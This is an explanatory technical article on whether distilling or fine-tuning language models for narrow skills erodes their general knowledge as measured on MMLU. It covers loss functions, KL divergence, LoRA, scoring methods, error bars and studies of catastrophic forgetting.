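# Whether distilling specialised skills preserves a language model's general abilities, as measured on MMLU

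## What distillation and forgetting mean here

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to give small, cheap models skills that large ones have, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or using external software tools. The training data usually cover little besides the skill being taught, and a neural network trained on something new can get worse at things it could do before. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. A common check is to give the model the same general test before and after training, often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law and biology.

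A general model trained on thousands of a teacher's tool-use answers may lose some of its knowledge of subjects such as law and biology. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained small models in this way in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*. Their teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, solved competition mathematics problems by writing and running code, and answered factual questions by searching the web. They collected 3,000 of its step-by-step records for each of the two tasks and trained the small models to imitate them. The MMLU score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.7% to 71.8%. Llama3.1-8B fell from 68.3% to 67.6%, and Gemma3-4B from 60.3% to 59.9%. These falls are small and are reported without error bars.

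Training for tool use can also have much worse results. *ToolWeaver* (2026) reports that a Llama-3-8B model's average over six general benchmarks, including MMLU, fell from 66.81% to 43.87% after it learned tools with ToolGen, an earlier method that adds one new token to the vocabulary for every tool. The two experiments show that outcomes vary widely, but they differ in model, data and method, so comparing them does not identify a cause.

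### Three cases

People use the word "distillation" for several arrangements, and the question about lost ability means something different in each.

In the experiment of Cao and colleagues, the student starts as a general model and learns from answers supplied by a different, stronger model, GPT-4.1. Training adjusts only the student's weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so only the student can forget. Forgetting is measured by comparing the student's MMLU score after distillation with its score before. The gap between student and teacher doesn't measure forgetting, because a small student usually scores below its teacher even before distillation. A student can also have more than one teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up with a separate teacher for each domain, where each question goes to the teacher for its domain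 and a single student learns from all of them.

A model can also learn to reproduce its own prompted behaviour through self-distillation, in which the teacher and student are the same model but the teacher gets extra context. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses this method to teach models facts from new documents. One copy of the model is frozen as the teacher, and another is trained as the student. The teacher computes token probabilities for a sentence with all the document's earlier sentences in its input. The student computes them without those earlier sentences, and training pulls its probabilities towards the teacher's. To match them, the student must store in its weights what the teacher had in its context. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes another version, in which the extra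 context is the reference solution to a problem. In both, the frozen teacher is the model as it was before training, so any ability the student loses is one the teacher had.

Some students never had much general ability. Ndubuaku, in *Needle*, presents a tool-calling model with only 26 million parameters, under a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B. The company Cactus trained it first on 200 billion tokens of unspecified text, then on 2 billion tokens of tool-calling examples that the company generated with Google's Gemini. The design omits the feed-forward layers of an ordinary language model, on the reasoning that a model need not memorise facts supplied in its input. Ndubuaku gives no MMLU score. A low score would be unsurprising, but it would not be evidence of forgetting, because no earlier version of the model knew more. The question of forgetting therefore applies only to narrow models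 that began as general ones, even though narrow models built from scratch may look the same in use.

### What the student trains on

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Pretraining* adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token well across a large, varied body of text. In *post-training*, developers make the model more useful by training it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems. In scores reported by Padmanabhan and colleagues, post-training raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 42.08% to 42.89% on a harder variant of MMLU, and from 57.19% to 80.70% on a test of following instructions. This suggests that the model acquired most of what an MMLU-type test measures before post-training began.

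*Fine-tuning* means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, usually narrower set of data. Its plainest form, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), uses fixed example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Cao and colleagues count only the tokens that the teacher wrote and skip the search results and program outputs in between. Nothing in the formula refers to anything outside the examples. If a change in the weights makes the right tool call more likely and a correct biology answer less likely, the loss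 goes down all the same.

The simplest kind of distillation is SFT on answers that a teacher wrote. It requires only text from the teacher, and Cao and colleagues used it to obtain the scores above.

Text shows only which token the teacher picked, though, and the teacher's full probabilities contain more information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) made this point in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which gave the technique its name. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and such ratios show how the classifier generalises. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After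 they corrected a single bias value for that digit, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A teacher's probabilities can therefore pass on information about things missing from the training examples.

For language models, matching probabilities means comparing the teacher's and the student's distributions at every position of a text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the two ways of choosing that text. It can be a fixed set of answers, written by people or by the teacher. Or the student can write it. The reason for the second choice is that a student that trains only on good answers never practises continuing from its own mistakes, and in use an early mistake affects every token after it. When the student writes the text, training minimises

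$$L_{\text{OD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_S$ is the student, $p_T$ is the teacher, $L_y$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step of that answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The update treats the sampled answer as fixed text, which keeps training stable.

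Training is *on-policy* when the text is sampled from the model being trained, and *off-policy* when it comes from any other source. Researchers disagree about whether on-policy training protects old skills. It takes more compute because the student has to keep generating new answers throughout, whereas off-policy training can reuse a stored set.

In self-distillation, a model serves as its own teacher. The training is on-policy only if the model being trained also wrote the text. Padmanabhan and colleagues use self-distillation, but they train on sentences from news-style and biomedical documents, so their text is off-policy.

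### The two directions of KL divergence

The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, but its value depends on which distribution comes first. With $v$ running over the vocabulary, the two versions are:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

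Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, each the name of a tool, and two students that miss the teacher's distribution in different ways.

| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| browse | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| delete | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Forward KL** | | 0.320 | 0.228 |
| **Reverse KL** | | 0.237 | 0.312 |

For student A, with natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.320. The reverse KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.376 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.237.

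The two measures rank the students in opposite order. Student A gives almost no probability to "browse", which the teacher often uses. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so A scores worse on it. Student B puts 0.40 on "delete", which the teacher rarely uses. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so B scores worse on that measure. Training with forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover every token the teacher might produce, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on some of the teacher's likely tokens and ignore the rest.

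Researchers tend to pair forward KL with off-policy text and reverse KL with on-policy text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) stress that the choice of which text the models process is separate from the choice of how to compare their probabilities on it. If an experiment changes both at once, its results cannot show which change reduced forgetting.

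### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

*Reinforcement learning* also comes up often in this literature. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Like distillation on the student's own samples, it is usually on-policy, but it provides much less feedback, often a single number for a whole answer, whereas a teacher supplies a full distribution at every token. Agarwal and colleagues combine the two methods in one objective that adds the reward and subtracts the distance from the teacher, with one setting to control the balance.

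*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers training can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, they contain 131,072 trainable numbers, 128 times fewer than the roughly 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

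LoRA can cause forgetting even though it keeps the old weights. The model computes with the sum of those weights and $BA$, and a large enough $BA$ can alter its answers on any subject. The change can always be undone by subtracting $BA$, which restores the original model. Cao and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, and the MMLU scores still changed slightly.

### Forgetting

Researchers were concerned about forgetting before language models existed. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits two papers with bringing it to their attention. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then taught it the 17 that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%, and by the fifteenth round it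 got none right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks as models of human memory and likewise found that they rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones.

French traces forgetting to the way neural networks store everything they learn in one shared set of weights, which is also what makes them useful. Training on a second task moves the weights from values that suit the first task to values that suit the second, and nothing keeps them at values that still work for the first.

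It is unclear how far this applies to a model like Qwen3-4B, which was trained on an enormous range of text before any fine-tuning. Early evidence on whether prior training prevents interference was mixed. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which the interference disappeared if the network had first trained on random samples from a domain with regular structure. Ratcliff tested a model with previously learned memories, among other variants, and none of them solved the problem.

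The early researchers also found that a network's score can fall even when it retains the information. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten, and found that relearning was often very quick. According to French, later work found that some forgetting is more severe than this.

Studies of language models mostly stick to scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues use the standard definition:

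$$\text{forgetting} = \text{score before training} - \text{score after training}$$

By this definition, Qwen3-4B's forgetting on MMLU in the tool-use experiment is 72.7 − 71.8 = 0.9 percentage points. A negative value means improvement. The same model gained 0.6 points on HellaSwag, another of the tests Cao and colleagues ran, so its forgetting there is −0.6 points. *Retention* is how much of its earlier performance a model keeps. There is no agreed threshold for calling forgetting "catastrophic". Piskorz and colleagues, for example, use "catastrophic forgetting" for any fall in the mean score over seven benchmarks outside the trained task.

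Averages like theirs can hide changes that cancel out. Qwen3-4B averaged 66.2% on Cao and colleagues' four general tests both before and after SFT. But besides the loss on MMLU, it lost 1.4 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and gained 1.4 points on a set of school science questions.

A handful of other benchmarks recur alongside MMLU:

- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question and more need for reasoning.
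- **HellaSwag** asks which of four endings best continues a short description of an everyday scene.
- **IFEval** tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
- **MATH** consists of competition mathematics problems, for which the model writes out a solution.
- **HumanEval** asks for short Python functions and runs them against tests.

The last three are generative benchmarks, in which the model has to write its own answer. MMLU is multiple choice, so the correct answer is always among the options shown to the model.

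## How MMLU is used to test for lost ability

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed MMLU to test the knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020), which makes it suitable for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on tool calls or program code should add little to that knowledge. If the score falls afterwards, the training has probably damaged either the knowledge itself or the model's ability to show it in a multiple-choice test.

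### What the test contains

Students gathered MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions according to the 2020 paper, but 14,042 in the released version.

The subjects differ greatly in size. Professional law has 1,534 questions. Moral scenarios, which tests whether a model can predict common moral judgements about everyday situations, has 895. Several subjects, including college chemistry, have only 100. The overall score is usually the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so professional law counts about fifteen times as much as college chemistry.

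One high-school mathematics question asks how many entries are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B, but someone who just subtracts 25 from 100 would choose A.

A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on MMLU, so a model that falls from 75% to 50% has lost a third of its score but half of its lead over guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% for online workers without special training and estimated 89.8% for experts. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9%.

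### Two ways of scoring an answer

In the original method, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. In the other method, the model writes a reply, and a search pattern or a second language model extracts the chosen letter.

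The two methods give the same result if the model starts its reply with the letter, but many models don't. Suppose the probabilities for a model's first token are 0.93 for "The", 0.03 for A, 0.02 for B, and 0.01 each for C and D. The first method records A, the most probable of the four letters. The second method lets the model write its reply, which will probably begin with "The" and may go on to give B as the answer.

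In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU using four models, which they instructed to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Score from letter probabilities | Score from written answers | Answers on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
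| Mistral-7b | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token gave little indication of its choice, and its score based on letter probabilities was barely above random guessing. Mistral usually began with the letter, and its scores from letter probabilities and written answers almost match. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers for every model except Mistral. *My Answer is C* (2024) likewise concludes that first-token scoring badly misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write.

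This matters for forgetting because fine-tuning can change how a model begins its replies. A model trained on code, for example, may open with a code block. The letter method then ranks four tokens that the model would hardly ever produce, while the extraction method may find no letter and mark the answer wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that some coding models embedded their answers in Python code, and that the measured loss depended heavily on the prompt and the extraction method. Researchers therefore need to use the same prompt and scoring before and after training, and to read a sample of the replies, because a change in format can still look like lost knowledge.

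### How large a fall has to be

A different selection of questions would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, which makes it possible to estimate how much the score depends on the selection. If a model answers a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

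$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy on all 14,042 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 14,042) = 0.0037, or about 0.4 percentage points. On 200 questions it is 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.7 points for the full test and 6 points for a 200-question sample.

Each of the two scores being compared has its own standard error. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For a fall from 75% to 74% on the full test, that is 0.52 points, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from just below zero to 2 points. Because the interval includes zero, this unpaired calculation would not show whether the model had lost anything.

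In a before-and-after test, though, the model answers the same questions twice. Most hard questions stay hard and most easy ones stay easy, so much of the error cancels out. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question and taking the standard error of those differences. With right-or-wrong answers, each difference is −1, 0 or +1. If $p_-$ is the share of answers that turned from right to wrong and $p_+$ is the share that turned from wrong to right, the formula becomes

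$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_- + p_+ - (p_- - p_+)^2}{n}}$$

If 6% of answers changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the net loss is 1 point. Its standard error on the full test is √((0.11 − 0.0001) / 14,042) = 0.0028, or 0.28 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the loss is clearly real.

| Standard error, in percentage points | 14,042 questions | 200 questions |
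|---|---|---|
| One score of 75% | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| Fall from 75% to 74%, unpaired | 0.52 | 4.4 |
| Same fall, paired (6% turn wrong, 5% turn right) | 0.28 | 2.3 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed and checks whether they split between losses and gains as evenly as coin tosses would. On the full test, about 843 answers went from right to wrong and 702 from wrong to right, a split so uneven that a fair coin would almost never produce it. On 200 questions the split would be 12 to 10, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 83% of the time. A 200-question sample is therefore too small to detect a loss of this size.

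Pairing could also settle results that now look doubtful. In the tool-use experiment of Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's score fell by 0.9 points. On the full test, the unpaired standard error would be about 0.54 points, too large to rule out chance. The paired calculation would rule it out if fewer than about 30% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Checking this only requires counting the changed answers, with no further training.

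These formulas leave out some sources of error. They treat the questions as independent, but a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. The formulas also omit variation between training runs, and a second run with a different random seed might lose more or less ability. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

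Written answers add further noise if the model samples its words at random. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of the same model can then differ by more than the reported gap between two models. One safeguard is to run the original model twice and count how many answers change without any training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Scoring by letter probabilities avoids the problem, because the probabilities are the same on every run. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. He suggests averaging several answers to each question instead. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

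### Two fine-tunes from 2026

Alignment researchers also compare MMLU scores before and after training. Harmon and colleagues cite work by Fernando and others in which supervised fine-tuning followed by training on human preferences lowered the MMLU score by about 2 points.

Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, made the same comparison with a model meant for industrial use. They had language models write multiple-choice questions based on Panasonic's technical documents, then trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the results. One version used 12,557 training examples from a larger Qwen model, and another used 25,252 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both improved by 13 to 15 points on new questions about the documents.

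The original model scored 72.13% on the full set of 14,042 MMLU questions. The version trained on Qwen's examples scored 70.87%, a drop of 1.26 points, or about 177 fewer correct answers. The version trained on Claude's examples scored 72.08%, or about seven fewer correct answers than the original.

The fall of 1.26 points is more than twice its unpaired standard error of 0.54, so the selection of questions is unlikely to explain it. But more than half of the fall comes from one subject, moral scenarios, where accuracy dropped from 51.17% to 40.45%, a net loss of 96 correct answers. The other 56 subjects together fell by about 0.6 points. Bakhtiari and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's replies in moral scenarios, because a change in answer format might be responsible. Until someone does, the overall figure is weak evidence that the model lost knowledge in most subjects.

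They credit the other version's better result to the quality of Claude's examples. That may be right, but the Claude set was also twice as large, and the comparison used only one model of each kind. They also treat gains in individual subjects, such as 7 points in college mathematics, as a sign of better reasoning. That subject has 100 questions, so the gain is seven answers, about one unpaired standard error. Among 57 subjects, several swings of that size would occur by chance. Both versions were also trained on multiple-choice questions, which may have helped maintain their MMLU scores.

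The second case is a code model. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) used QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a model whose frozen weights are stored at lower precision, to train Qwen3-8B on 4,633 examples. The model learned to write programs in FORM, a language that particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions. Chargeishvili checked for side effects with MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (school-level mathematics word problems). The last column below applies Miller's unpaired formula to the published scores.

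| Test | Questions | Before | After | Change (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | −2.6 | −3.8 to −1.4 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | −1.5 | −7.0 to +4.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | −0.6 | −11.0 to +9.8 |

Chargeishvili concludes that QLoRA prevented catastrophic forgetting, since no score fell by more than 2.6 points. The largest fall, on MMLU, is the only one that is statistically clear. The model had a net loss of about 239 correct answers, which is four times the standard error and about 5% of its lead over guessing. It therefore did lose some ability, whether or not the loss counts as catastrophic. The change on GSM8K amounts to three problems and the change on HumanEval to one. Both results are compatible with a gain, and also with a much larger loss than the one on MMLU. McNemar's test, which Chargeishvili uses to compare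 models on the FORM tasks, would have reduced this uncertainty.

The paper describes its 9,183 MMLU questions as the full test set, although the released set has 14,042. The evaluation probably used at most 200 questions per subject, because that cap gives exactly 9,183, with 5,200 from the 26 subjects that reach it and 3,983 from the other 31. The before-and-after comparison still holds if both scores come from the same questions, but the cap changes how much each subject counts, so two papers can report different overall losses for the same damage. Moral scenarios makes up 6.4% of the full test but only 2.2% of the capped one, so the industrial model's collapse on that subject would have lowered the overall score by 0.23 points with the cap and 0.68 without it.

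### Counting the answers that were lost

An overall score shows only the net change. In the example above, 843 answers turned wrong, but the net loss was only about 140. Harmon and colleagues argue that such averages hide real losses, because remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They separately measure *forgetting*, $F$, the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and *backward transfer*, $BT$, the share that go from wrong to right.

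Some of these changes are luck. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having known the answer either time. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Let $a$ be its accuracy and $g$ the share of questions on which it guesses. Only guesses can be wrong, and a guess is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$, so

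$$1 - a = g\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

The share of lucky guesses, $x$, is $g/k$. Solving the first equation for $g$ and dividing by $k$ gives

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

A model that scores 80% on four-option questions thus has 0.20 / 3 = 6.7% lucky guesses, and truly knows 73.3% of the answers. A lucky guess shows up as forgetting if the model gets the question wrong after training. If the two events are independent, the expected share of such cases is the product of their probabilities, which Harmon and colleagues subtract from the raw count:

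$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}) \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, which means that no answers changed from wrong to right. The chance term is (0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.02, so the formula gives 10 − 2 = 8 points. The paper gives about 6, which does not follow from the formula.

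The chance term is the same for backward transfer, so the correction does not affect the net change. With 6% of answers turning wrong and 5% turning right, and accuracy falling from 75% to 74%, the chance term is 2.2 points in each direction. Adjusted forgetting is then 3.8 points and adjusted backward transfer is 2.8, which still differ by 1 point. The method adds an estimate of how much knowledge changed while the score stayed nearly the same.

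That estimate is rough because the independence assumption is doubtful. The formula uses the model's overall error rate after training, which is 30% in the 80-to-70 example. But if the model guessed at a question before training and guesses again afterwards, it will be wrong 75% of the time. This would raise the chance term from 2 points to as much as 5. A lightly trained model, though, may repeat its old guesses, in which case luck would change hardly any answers.

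### Faulty questions, memorised answers and high scores

Some MMLU questions have no reliable answer. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from every subject, producing a corrected sample called MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test, or about 900 questions, is faulty. The most common fault is an unclear question. The answer key is wrong for an estimated 1.42% of questions.

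The faults cluster in certain subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct. When Gema and colleagues counted only the virology questions without faults, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first.

Faulty questions distort a before-and-after comparison less than a ranking of models, because the same questions appear both times, but they can still obscure small changes. If a model switches from an answer wrongly marked as correct to the right one, its score falls. A fall of a few tenths of a point could come partly from such cases, so it helps to repeat the comparison using only the sound questions.

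Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the questions came from public websites and a model's pretraining data may include them and their answers. Memorised text is highly predictable to a model, so Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 scored higher in subjects whose questions were more predictable to it. It did not, which suggested that it had not memorised them.

That result covers only one model from 2020. Gema and colleagues later found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models had memorised the answer key. Their own breakdown of the faults weakens this explanation, because a model can agree with the key on most of these questions without having seen it. Of the 18 faulty law questions, 11 had more than one correct answer and only two had a wrong key. Of the 13 faulty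 formal logic questions, nine had more than one correct answer and one had a wrong key.

Memorised answers complicate a study of forgetting because they raise the MMLU score before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning disrupts them, the model seems to lose knowledge when it has lost only test answers. New training data that contain MMLU questions can instead hide forgetting, since the score may hold steady or rise while other knowledge fades.

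By mid-2024 the strongest models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, scored about 88% on MMLU, near the 2020 estimate for experts. Scores this high leave little room to measure improvement, and by 2025 developers had partly replaced MMLU with harder tests such as MMLU-Pro. MMLU can still be used to check for forgetting, because a high score has plenty of room to fall. The small models that researchers usually fine-tune are further from the maximum score, and those in the experiments above started between 60% and 77%.

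Besides its difficulty, MMLU-Pro's ten options per question also help for this purpose, because a random guesser scores 10% instead of 25% and fewer answers change through luck. In the 80-to-70 example, the chance term shrinks from 2 points to 0.7.

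## The view that new skills overwrite old ones

French attributed forgetting to the fact that a neural network stores everything it learns in a single set of weights. Language models share this design, so on this view narrow training should normally lower an MMLU score, and a steady score would need explaining.

### How training on one task damages another

Each training step begins by computing the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The step then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a new task with loss $L_{\text{new}}$, the update is

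$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

where the *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The old tasks appear nowhere in this formula.

A model with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, can serve as an example. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the new task is to output 2 for the input (1, 0). Both weights start at 1, so the model gets the old task right (1 + 1 = 2) and the new task wrong (it outputs 1 instead of 2).

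Take half the squared error on the new task as the loss, $\tfrac12(w_1-2)^2$. Its gradient is $(w_1 - 2,\ 0)$. With a learning rate of 0.5, training goes as follows:

| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New answer (should be 2) | Old answer (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1 | 1.875 | 2.875 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

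The error on the new task halves at every step, while the answer to the old task drifts from 2 towards 3. The weights (2, 0) would give the correct answer on both tasks, but training never reaches them because the new input's second entry is zero, so the gradient never changes $w_2$.

Adding the old task's error to the loss solves the problem. The first step is the same as before, since the old answer is still right and contributes no gradient. After that step the old answer is 2.5, and its error contributes a gradient of (0.5, 0.5). The next step therefore leaves $w_1$ at 1.5 and lowers $w_2$ to 0.75, and further steps lead to (2, 0).

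Now suppose the model also has to keep a second old skill, answering 1 to the input (0, 1). The starting weights handle both old tasks, but no pair of weights can handle all three, because the old tasks together require $w_1 = 1$ and the new one requires $w_1 = 2$. Training on all three at once ends at $w_1 = 5/3$ and $w_2 = 2/3$, where every answer is wrong by a third. With one old task, the model forgot only because the training loss left that task out, but with two it has too few weights, so no training method can avoid some error.

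In a model with billions of weights, a small step on the new task changes the loss on an old one by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

A training step on the new skill improves the old one if the two skills' gradients point in broadly the same direction, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. Sharing weights therefore makes interference possible at every step, but not certain.

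### Large losses in language models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence from MMLU in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained each model on five writing tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. Training on each task used no data from the others. The scores below are averages over MMLU's four subject groups, and the last two columns subtract the 25% expected from random guessing.

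| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Lead over guessing before (pp) | Lead after (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1b | 27.19% | 23.84% | 2.19 | −1.16 |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 30.04% | 24.29% | 5.04 | −0.71 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1b | 33.08% | 25.61% | 8.08 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-7b | 37.27% | 24.05% | 12.27 | −0.95 |
| Alpaca-7b | 39.29% | 29.88% | 14.29 | 4.88 |

Four of the five models ended at about the level of guessing. Luo and colleagues report that forgetting became more severe as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, but they also point out that the models started with different scores and finished with similar ones. BLOOMZ-1.1b started only 2 points above guessing, so it could not have lost 7. The larger models started further above that level, so the comparison is little evidence of whether size makes a model more prone to forgetting.

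Alpaca is LLaMA-7b after further training on 52,000 general instructions, and it kept about a third of its lead over chance, while LLaMA kept none. Luo and colleagues conclude that varied instruction training protects a model in later fine-tuning. It may do so partly by teaching the model to answer questions in a stable format. Format probably affected other scores too. mT0-3.7b, a model of a different design, fell from 30.99% to 20.14%. This is more than ten standard errors below chance, so the model must have been choosing wrong answers systematically.

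More recent studies have used models with more general ability to lose. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied training that shortens a model's reasoning. Models often solve mathematics problems by writing out their steps, which is slow. CoLaR, an earlier method, trains a model to replace those steps with vectors, lists of numbers that go straight back into the model without being turned into text. Xie and colleagues developed a selective version that compresses only the stretches a small added network marks as safe to compress. It leaves the rest, typically the numbers and arithmetic, as text. They tested both methods on general benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

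| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.07% | 37.63% | 61.64% |
| After CoLaR | 25.44% | 32.34% | 50.80% |
| After selective compression | 42.26% | 38.48% | 61.93% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

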